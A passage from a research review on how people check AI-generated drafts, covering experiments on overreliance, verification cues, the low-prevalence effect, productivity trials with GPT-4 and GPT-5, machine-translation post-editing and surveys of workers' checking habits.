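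Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the pattern. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite an older study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people relied less on an automated aid when they were held accountable for accuracy. A lawyer who signs a court paper under New York's model rule faces something closer to that accountability than to a ten-cent payment.

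When the AI is often right, relying on it less can also do harm. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's suggestion or solve it themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they solved the photograph themselves and got it right. A third group also earned 3p, but got an extra 6p for solving it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

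The first group accepted the AI's suggestion 50.5% of the time, the second 13.0% and the third 19.9%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. The paper reports these small differences in accuracy as highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04 for a standardised difference of 0.09. With groups of 60, that difference would normally give a t-value of about 0.5. The way the paper weights participants seems to overstate the certainty of its results, but this hardly affects the finding on reliance because the fall was so large.

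The bonus for independent work also led some people to game it. In the second group, people chose to solve the photograph themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of them must have honestly agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the bonus. Huang and colleagues' model supports rewarding workers for checking when the employer can observe it. A firm that tried this by counting opened sources might get the same behaviour, because workers can open a source in a second without reading it.

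### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that participants had different ways to check. In the maze, someone worried about a wrong answer could trace the AI's route to see whether it hit a wall. Johnson's participants could download the tutorial and reread the symptoms, but they had no independent answer to look up. Looking longer at an ambiguous picture can increase a person's doubts without giving her any new information.

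Holstein and colleagues give a formula that makes this clearer. A person who wants the best result for herself, after allowing for effort, accepts the AI's advice when

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(own) are the chances that the AI and her own work are right, λ is the effort of doing the work, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Higher stakes make the last term smaller, so effort counts for less in the decision. They don't change either probability.

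Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and checking a source would make the adviser right 95% of the time. She should check if the effort is worth less to her than a quarter of what is at stake, so higher stakes can make checking worthwhile. But if she has no source and thinks she would be right only 65% of the time, she should accept the AI's answer whether she stands to lose a pound or a thousand. Johnson's participants may have reasoned this way, although those who gave up a right answer were underestimating themselves.

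The AI's error rate matters too. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants did better by distrusting an AI that was almost always wrong, but the same distrust would have led Johnson's participants to reject many correct diagnoses. Participants' earnings also depended on each answer in the maze and film experiments, but on accuracy over the whole session in Johnson's, so it was not obvious how much money any one diagnosis was worth.

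This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. An experiment would have to give some participants a source to consult and others none, and raise the stakes for half of each group. If the explanation is right, worrying about the notice period helps the adviser only when it makes her check the statute.

### Sources, marked doubt and warnings

High stakes can make the adviser more careful without showing her where to look. Other experiments have added cues to the AI's answer that might direct her attention, and the most useful so far is a link to a source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations led them to accept more of both, although an explanation that contradicted itself could make people more wary. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin review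 such studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) and suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had a chatbot begin some of its answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of those answers and 30% of the others. When they opened a source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the source supported it and 16% of the time if the source was unrelated.

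The pilot had only six participants, and its figures are odd. They imply that when people hadn't opened an answer's source, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was irrelevant, but only about 62% if it was relevant. People shouldn't be able to tell whether a source is relevant without opening it. The pilot is a reason to run a larger study, but a weak basis for any rule.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested colour cues instead of words. Twenty-six media and storytelling professionals edited scripts with an AI assistant that quoted from a fixed collection of research documents. In one version, software compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a close match, yellow for a partial one or red for a weak one. Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.35 times in this version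 and 3.46 times in the plain one.

That increase is less impressive than it looks, because about 95% of the movements were over the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have. The ordinary citation badges got only about 1.2 movements per person, fewer than in the plain version. The abstract also reports that people viewed more sources, but the average rose only from 1.77 to 2.58, which could easily be chance.

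The colours directed attention to the right places. People who used both kinds of citation marker hovered over each weak-match underline 3.24 times on average, and over each strong-match underline 0.86 times. The warnings were usually justified, since 79 of the 84 quotations marked yellow or red were wrong. But Xu and colleagues measured clicks, ratings and opinions, so their study can't show whether the finished scripts contained fewer errors. A green underline means only that the words closely match the source, which might still not support the point.

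*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of presenting AI advice in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two questions about the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some of the advice included a reminder to verify it, some had uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and some implied the answer without stating it.

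The cues generally reduced overreliance, but they often made people reject good advice too. Only the reminder improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues chose questions that people couldn't easily answer with a search engine. This kept the test fair, but left participants who read "Remember to verify this information" with little to check it against except their own reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same reminder would affect someone with a legal database open.

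The other evidence on general warnings is discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used the AI's advice on diagnoses. In another study they review, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but false claims written by AI influenced them as much as before.

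Telling people where a system fails seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, in three tasks. These people detected more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. For the adviser, a useful description might be "this tool often cites real cases that don't support the point". She would then know to read the cited decision, whereas a general warning gives her as much reason to doubt the greeting as the citation. Somebody has to measure the tool's errors before writing such a description, and Williams complains that error rates are scarce.

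### The untested step in tiered rules

Blanchard and colleagues separate verification and reliance from skepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Other studies often mix up the three. An adviser might doubt the notice period an AI gives and use it anyway, or look it up and misread the statute. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people using an AI with planted misinformation, in which participants who relied on the AI too much sometimes hesitated over a false claim and then accepted it.

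All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. So when a warning doesn't change people's decisions, we usually can't tell whether they ignored it or took it seriously but couldn't find the error. A manager would need to know which, because better warnings might help people who ignored the warning, but people who couldn't find the error would need better access to sources.

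They also distinguish two reasons for doubting an answer. Something in it may look odd, or the reader may know that this kind of content is often wrong or has serious consequences. Every tiered rule depends on the second reason. The adviser is supposed to check the notice period because it is a statement of law, even if the sentence looks fine.

None of the studies in the review compared different categories of content within one experiment. A study of medical advice, for example, used only medical questions. If its participants were wary, the reason might have been the subject, the AI or being in a study. To test whether the subject mattered, the same experiment would also need to include less risky content.

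This gap affects the usual advice, the AI Policy Consortium's four levels and Gogovi's rule for students. They may rank content correctly, but the review found no evidence that people who know the ranking check citations more than greetings, or catch more errors when they do. A ranking could do harm if people read the parts marked for "light review" less carefully than they would have without a rule. Some serious errors will be in those parts, such as a wrong date for the Harlow agreement in the memo's greeting.

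The third group in Holstein and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a tiered rule. The screen showed which photographs carried the extra bonus, and people accepted the AI's suggestion for 10% of those, compared with 45% of the others. So people can use a label to decide where to direct their effort, although the screen also showed the AI's confidence, which must explain part of the difference. On the photographs with a bonus, accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 52.4% for people who saw the same photographs without a bonus. The adviser has a further problem, because nobody has labelled the sentences in her memo.

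A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give lawyers a memo with one error in each of its four parts, then tell half the lawyers to rank the claims by risk and the other half to check everything equally. They could record which sources the lawyers open and which errors they correct. Some recent studies use suitable methods. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) records whether people follow links or search the web separately from whether they accept the answer. *U-Lens* (2026) requires people to spend five "verification credits" on the parts of an answer they think are important to check, which could show how they rank different kinds of claim.

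### When errors are rare

In many of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good tool is on an easy task. It was wrong on 30% of Johnson's X-rays and nearly all of the film questions, and Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often on the logic questions. By contrast, an adviser who reviews mostly correct memos may read dozens before she meets a serious error, and people are bad at spotting things they rarely see.

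Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a particular letter or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In the first of these experiments, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too, so experience doesn't remove it. Targets are present in well under 1% of cases in real cancer screening and baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

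If reviewers of text behaved the same way, a better tool would still leave fewer errors in finished work, but the reduction would be proportionally smaller than the drop in the tool's error rate. If 50 of 100 drafts each contained an error and reviewers missed 7% of errors, an average of 3.5 would remain. If only one draft contained an error and reviewers missed 30%, the average would be 0.3. The tool's errors would fall by a factor of 50, but the errors that reviewers missed would fall by a factor of only about 12. Lijo's search model doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the average time needed to find an error stays the same however rare errors become.

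Higher stakes help only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others than when all earned the same. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. This is a problem for checking the notice period, where an error may be both rare and very expensive.

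Slowing down or adding a second reader may not help either. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. A firm could try something similar by planting known errors in practice drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, though it would have to make sure no planted error reached a client.

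Inattention may be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. The same thing could happen to an adviser checking her twentieth error-free memo of the week.

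These studies used images, so the size of the effect in written documents is unknown. The effect probably matters most for a light review, which is also a search for something that looks wrong. Comparing the notice period with the statute is different, because the adviser has a specific number to find and compare whether or not the memo is wrong. She can still misread the statute or skip the comparison after a long run of correct memos, but she doesn't have to notice that anything looks odd.

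## Experiments on time and quality: when light review was enough

Testing whether skimming AI drafts does any harm requires measuring both how long the work takes and how good it is, and comparing people who used AI with similar people who didn't. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or have easier tasks. Two large experiments on professional work did all of this, both with models from 2023.

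### Writing with no facts to check

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked 453 college-educated professionals to do two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Before the second task, half got access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. They took an average of 17 minutes on that task, compared with 27 for the others. Graders who didn't know who had used AI gave their work an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

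Most participants who used ChatGPT reviewed its text lightly or not at all. A third said they submitted its first output unedited, and 53% said they edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and most of their changes were superficial. People who spent longer on the text didn't get higher grades, and the submissions scored no better than unedited ChatGPT output. Some participants could earn an extra $3 for a grade of six or seven, but ChatGPT reduced their time by about as much as everyone else's.

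So the graders saw no loss of quality from light review. But the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, not precise facts. Noy and Zhang considered open-ended research tasks but decided they couldn't afford to fact-check the results. A grader could notice a clumsy press release, but nobody checked whether a plausible statistic in it was true. Participants also chose how long to edit, so those who edited longest may have started with the weakest drafts, which would hide any benefit from editing.

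This is reasonable evidence for skimming the opening paragraph of the adviser's memo, which is a small piece of delicate, generic writing, but it isn't evidence about the notice period. Noy and Zhang expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved. For the memo it could remove the saving, because ChatGPT saved only ten minutes in their experiment, and the best checking time in the search model was about twelve minutes for a citation with a 10% error rate. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it didn't know about their company's customers or products.

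### A task chosen to mislead the model

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The article appeared in March 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 reached the last task about 25% sooner, completed more of the tasks and scored over 30% higher for quality, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality on this kind of work.

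The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in the interview notes pointed to a different answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. Some of the consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

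| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting introduction | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI had the same interview notes as everyone else, so they could have checked GPT-4's answer against an independent source. Many of them evidently missed what the notes implied. The experiment varied access to AI, not how closely people checked, so it can't show how many of the wrong answers a closer reading would have caught. The AI group that received an introduction to prompting was even faster than the other AI group and less often right, though the difference in correctness could be chance.

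The last column of the table matters most for light review. It shows scores from graders who judged how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was without knowing the right answer. Even among wrong recommendations, they gave higher scores to those written with AI. After adjusting for differences between the consultants, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about seven, while a right one written without AI scored about six. A partner who read only for sense and tone would therefore have tended to prefer wrong recommendations written with AI to right ones written without it.

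For the shoe tasks, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also used graders with experience in footwear design, who confirmed the higher scores. The researchers take this as strong evidence that AI text wasn't simply fooling the graders. That inference is fair for shoe ideas, which have no correct answer, but it doesn't apply to work like the brand case, where the conclusion can be false.

### The price of a wrong recommendation

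Lijo applies his break-even defect cost, the minutes saved divided by the extra errors let through, to the brand case. Consultants with GPT-4 alone saved 6.8 minutes each and gave 13.9 more wrong recommendations per hundred, so the break-even is 6.8 / 0.139, or about 49 minutes. For those who also had the prompting introduction, it is 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes. Using AI on this task saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes.

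Doing the whole task without AI took 37.7 minutes. If a colleague spotted the mistake before the report left the firm, redoing the work from scratch would just about fit within 48 minutes. Once the client had started investing in the wrong brand, the loss would be far greater. For the adviser, 48 minutes is more than the 20 she loses to a misjudged opening and far less than the 600 she loses to a bad citation.

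Allowing only for sampling error in the share of wrong answers, the figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 minutes for the group with the introduction and from about 30 to 190 minutes for the other group. Even 190 minutes is far below the cost of the bad citation.

The figure of about 47 minutes saved per wrong recommendation also comes from a single task, which the researchers picked because the model was bad at it. Suppose that only one task in ten is like this, and that AI saves 11.5 minutes on each of the other nine with no extra errors. The time saved per wrong recommendation then rises tenfold, to about 470 minutes. To do this calculation, a firm needs to know what share of its tasks the model is bad at, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the consultants couldn't tell in advance which kind of task they had.

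Lijo adds that the results don't prove the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. A consultant who knew the error rate but had little to lose might also have checked very little. Consultants in the bottom 5% lost recognition that counts towards their bonus, so they had some money at stake, but this was much less serious than losing a client.

### Review time as a limit on the saving

Better models make fewer mistakes, but someone may still have to read what they write. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested models on tasks that experienced professionals had built from their own jobs. On a set of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, by their own estimates, while other experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

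This was not a randomised trial of people working with AI. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what would happen if an expert had the model do each task, reviewed the result and redid the task from scratch whenever it fell short. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work to the human expert's 39% of the time. The expected time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

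which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the figure is 1.39. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, one attempt followed by a redo was slower than not using AI at all.

Lijo points out that the time needed to fix poor drafts drives this result. If fixes took no time, the expected time would be 113.5 minutes and the expert would be 3.56 times as fast, the most GPT-5 could achieve in a workflow that reviews everything. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a better one would barely raise this limit. Even an instant model that was never wrong would make the expert only 404 / 109, or about 3.7, times as fast unless review became quicker.

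The truth for GPT-5 probably lies between these extremes. Other experts rated how bad GPT-5's work was in the cases where it had lost to a person's. They rated about 29% of these cases bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable or even better than the human version. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic cases, which make up at most about 18% of all tasks, the work would go roughly 2.2 times as fast.

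An expert who skips the review saves 109 minutes per task, by the same figures, but lets through bad work up to 18% of the time. By Deming's rule, skipping is the better choice if a bad deliverable takes less than about 17 hours (1,020 minutes) to deal with, which is about two and a half times as long as the task itself takes. The catastrophic cases include wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

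The 109 minutes may also differ from the time a real check takes, because graders were comparing each deliverable with at least one other version. An expert who reads a single version might be quicker, while one who traces every figure to its source might be slower. The calculation also assumes the review is perfect, since nobody checked afterwards what the graders had missed.

### Thorough checks that used up the saving

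*GDPval*'s low estimates match the experience of some people who check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about equal to their usual standard (4.86 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant equal). They reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify them in full.

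The checks turned up one minor concern and nothing that endangered a patient. But the sample is too small to show that a lighter review would have been enough. If the true rate of dangerous errors were 12%, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none in 24 cases. Only three physicians took part, and they rated the time saved instead of measuring it.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a similar experience among researchers who tried several ways of producing a review with AI. The version that relied most on the model seemed competent at first, but to check its accuracy and depth they had to take it apart and rebuild it, which used up much of the time they had expected to save. This is the researchers' own judgement of a few documents, without a control group.

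Checking can also be worth the extra time. Lijo summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning, the reverse of the trade-off in the brand case. In a trial of programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI seems to have slowed the work without improving it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and fixing the work after a colleague's review took 14.9 minutes instead of 9.7, though the difference in fixing time could be due to chance.

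### Post-editing machine translation

Post-editing, or correcting machine translations, is the closest established parallel to reviewing an AI draft, and two older studies found that it saved time. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), bank translators either post-edited or worked with only a translation memory, a store of earlier translations. Post-editing let them produce 60% more words an hour in French but only 9% more in Italian. Two experts rated the results of both methods about equally good, though they scored only four translations for each method and language.

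*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that post-editing saved 63% of the time overall, though individual results ranged from a 7% loss in words per hour to a 410% gain. The paper also counts the machine-translated segments that each translator accepted without changes. According to the paper, these may indicate good machine output but also call for a closer look at quality. The same doubt applies to the third of Noy and Zhang's group who submitted ChatGPT's text unchanged.

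*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) comes closest to comparing two depths of review. Texts normally went to a post-editor and then to a second reviewer, but some output from the best translation system went straight to the second reviewer. Reviewers spent much longer on this unedited output than on the same system's output after post-editing, but not much longer than they spent on post-edited texts on average. They also changed it less than they changed some of the texts that a post-editor had already corrected. For a strong system, the first round of editing may therefore have added little. But the reviewers still had the original beside them, so this supports dropping one of two proper checks, but not relying on a read-through without the source.

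A more recent study, *QE4PE* (2025), showed some post-editors highlights on words that were likely to be wrong, to help them decide where to look. The highlights alone didn't predict how fast people worked. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the post-editors who had used highlights were slower with them than without, some taking up to twice as long. The extra time might be worthwhile if they were catching more errors, but highlights don't necessarily save time.

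Translators have long distinguished light editing from full editing, but none of these four studies compared the two by telling some translators to edit lightly and others to edit fully. The studies therefore don't show how many more errors light editing leaves.

### Fixing the depth of review

People seem to decide how much to edit partly by how smoothly the text reads. In an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and they changed the AI's abstracts less. They were also more confident in their edits when an abstract read more smoothly, whoever had written it. But editors with doctorates changed the AI's abstracts more than the human ones. They may have seen problems that the others missed, though we can't tell from the amount of editing alone.

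To compare the time light review and full verification take and the errors they leave in something like the adviser's memo, researchers would have to assign AI drafts at random to one or the other, time both and audit the finished memos blind. If light review left a serious error in 3% of memos and full verification left one in 1%, researchers would need about 770 memos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Noy and Zhang's experiment had 453 participants in total.

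Lijo ran a small experiment of this kind in 2026, with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page briefs that each gave nine figures from company filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and Lijo set how many lookups it could make.

| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures corrected |
|---|---|
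| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (every line) | 100% |

The zero in the first row is less informative than it seems, because Lijo counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure, which it could hardly do without seeing the accounts. With one lookup, the reviewer did better than chance because it had some idea which figure looked suspicious. With each extra lookup, it caught roughly eight or nine more errors per hundred, with little sign of the shrinking returns that the search model predicts. Checking a third of the figures still left more than half of the errors in place. These percentages are rough, since each row is based on only 25 faulty drafts.

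Lijo also let the reviewer choose how many lookups to make and varied what it was told about the error rate. Of the drafts, 30% contained errors. When the reviewer knew this, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. At three minutes per lookup, this saved about 21 minutes a brief, or about 95 minutes for each wrong figure that got through. The instructions had equated each escaped error with a loss of 600 minutes.

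An automatic comparison with the filings found no mistakes in the 140 briefs without planted errors, all written by Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, which had no information about the error rate, checked every figure in 20 of them and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write the brief and Sonnet check it took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write it alone. If the 140 briefs count as independent, which Lijo admits is generous, the true error rate is very probably below 2.1%. Checking every line would have been worthwhile only if the rate were above 4.5%, so here it was safe to skip the check. That holds for short briefs in which a recent model copies figures from filings it has been given, so the adviser would need her own count of errors in notice periods.

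## What people say they check and what they let through

Lijo's AI reviewer left a record of every figure it looked up. People reading AI drafts at work usually don't, so much of the evidence on checking habits comes from asking people. Their answers vary a lot with the question's wording. Workplace records avoid that problem, but they show what happened to a draft, such as an edit, approval or correction, and not how carefully anyone read it.

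### How the question changes the answer

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports on an online survey of 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted in the winter of 2024–25. Of the respondents, 38% said they always verify the chatbot's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do.

The researchers think their sample represents people from similar cultural backgrounds, because it is large and varied for a qualitative study. But they recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and people chose whether to answer. The survey also included an example of a hallucination, which alarmed some participants who hadn't known about the problem. One of them had often used ChatGPT to summarise texts and now wondered whether to stop. Seeing the example may have made participants' answers more cautious than they otherwise would have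 been.

A much larger survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The full results are in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Among employees who use AI, 34% said they had never "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work, 24% said they had done so rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often. The survey report adds the last two groups together to get the 66% who have relied on output without critically evaluating it.

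*Calibrated Trust* cites the 66% as the share of employees who rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. More than a third of the 66% answered "rarely", so the figure would include an adviser who skipped a check once. "Evaluating" is also a looser word than "verifying", because someone who reads a draft critically without opening a source could truthfully say she had evaluated it.

In the same survey, employees also reported how often they practise five good habits, including "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it". For each habit, between 46% and 56% answered "most of the time" or "always". This fits with the 66%, because a person can check most of the time and still have skipped some checks. A headline writer could use one question to report that two-thirds of employees don't check, or the other to report that about half check regularly.

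*Calibrated Trust* also cites a survey by the consultancy EY, in which 27% of people in Germany said they verify AI content regularly. In the smaller survey, where two-thirds of the participants lived in Germany, 38% said they always do, even though "always" is a stricter standard than "regularly". The most likely reason is that the smaller survey attracted more careful people, or people who wanted to seem careful.

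In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked about particular tasks instead of general habits. They paid 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe three real examples each and answer yes or no to whether they had thought critically in each one. Participants said yes for 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

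| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibrated Trust* | 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Whether they verify output | 38% always, 51% selectively, 11% never |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | How often they had relied on output without evaluating it | 34% never, 24% rarely, 42% sometimes or more |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | How often they practise five habits, including verifying accuracy | 46–56% most of the time or always, depending on the habit |
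| Lee and colleagues | 319 people who use AI at work every week | Whether they thought critically in a particular task | Yes in 59% of 936 examples |

Asking about a particular task probably gets better answers than asking about habits, because people have something definite to remember. But participants chose their own examples and may have picked the ones they remembered best or were proudest of.

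All of these questions measure numbers of people or tasks, not errors. The Melbourne survey comes closest to measuring errors. In it, 56% of employees who use AI said they had made mistakes in their work because of it (25% rarely and 31% more often). That figure leaves out unnoticed mistakes, and people who check carefully may report more mistakes because they find more. In the same survey, 58% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, while 10% said it had made them worse.

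### What people count as checking

The adviser might honestly believe that she always verifies AI output because she looks up every court case. She would be wrong if she never compared the revenue figure with the client's accounts. *Calibrated Trust* found similar contradictions among some participants, who said they always verify output but also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries.

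Lee and colleagues give the most detailed account of what people mean by critical thinking. Before answering, participants read examples that included checking the tone of an AI-written email and verifying program code. Both counted equally towards the 59%, although checking tone is light review and verifying code can be a real test. Some participants were thinking of improving their prompts or changing the style, neither of which would expose a wrong notice period.

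The researchers sorted the written answers into types. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing the output with something outside it, and 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. Together, that is at most 137 people, or 43%. The share who described verification in the strict sense must be lower, because the first group includes people who relied on their own knowledge or asked a second AI tool. The other participants may still verify some things, since people leave things out when they describe a single task.

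Some of the participants who verified did it well. A nurse who had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics compared it with her hospital's guidelines. A pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional review because she might face suspension if it was wrong. The usual advice is meant for cases like these, where the stakes are clear and the person has a source and knows how to use it.

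### What people go by

About a quarter of participants in *Calibrated Trust* go by the likely consequences of an error. One of them said they are more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would do more damage, when their own knowledge can't settle the question, and when the answer seems illogical. The first two criteria come close to the stakes and visibility that the adviser has to weigh. The third catches only noticeable errors. Other participants relied on the third alone, including one who said they check only answers that "seem wrong or unclear".

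Another participant said they trust the tool completely if it is all right to be wrong, and 70–80% if the answer has to be correct. This is a sensible guide to behaviour, but it confuses trust with checking. Trust should depend only on the tool's error rate, while the amount of checking should also depend on the stakes. Someone who confuses the two may conclude that a tool is reliable for everyday questions, when she knows only that its mistakes on them haven't mattered.

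Students also seem to base their trust on how well the tool performs more than on the stakes. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, to rate their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks from one to five. Finding sources scored lowest at 2.19, and summarising scored highest at 3.05. Bouyzourn and Birch describe finding sources as high-stakes, but their survey didn't ask about stakes. Entertainment scored almost as low (2.22), even though a bad joke does no harm. The students more likely thought ChatGPT was poor at both tasks.

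Their distrust of citations matches the usual advice. But students who trusted ChatGPT's references more also tended to trust it more in general (ρ = 0.312, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). That was the strongest link for any task, and Bouyzourn and Birch interpret it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on machines. The evidence for this is weak, because the next strongest links were 0.236 for problem-solving and 0.229 for gathering information, and with 115 students the differences could easily be due to chance. Students' general opinion of ChatGPT's expertise was much more strongly linked to overall trust, at 0.551. Students who rate everything generously would also produce this pattern, even if they never used a false reference.

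Two of the students interviewed based their trust in ChatGPT on experience. One had begun to trust it for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that some didn't exist. The other trusted it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Running the program gives him an independent test of each answer. Readers have no such test for a summary if they haven't read the original, because they can't see what is missing. Yet summarizing was the task for which the Edinburgh students trusted AI most, and the one where some people who "always verify" were less careful.

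Lee and colleagues found that each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with half the odds that a participant reported critical thinking. A 60% chance of thinking critically would fall to about 43% with one more point. The odds were about a third higher for each point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task or evaluate the output. General trust in AI made no measurable difference once the researchers had allowed for confidence in the task, as one would expect from Lee and See's idea of functional specificity.

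Less scrutiny isn't necessarily a fault. The survey didn't measure whether the output was right, so it can't separate calibrated trust from overtrust.

In the survey, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people reported critical thinking when they created something, looked for information or asked for advice. If people were following the usual advice, they should have been more critical of information than of drafts. The yes-or-no question may have hidden a difference, because checking a draft's tone counted as much as opening a source. Still, this result provides no evidence that people check information more critically than drafts without being told to.

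### Reasons for letting a draft through

Most of the reasons people gave Lee and colleagues for not thinking critically make economic sense. The most common was trust in the tool, which 83 of 319 participants mentioned, while 55 thought the task was trivial and 44 had no time. A sales representative said that having to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job left little time to think about the output. The employer may see only whether the quota is met, as in Huang and colleagues' model, where a worker skips checks because someone else bears most of the loss.

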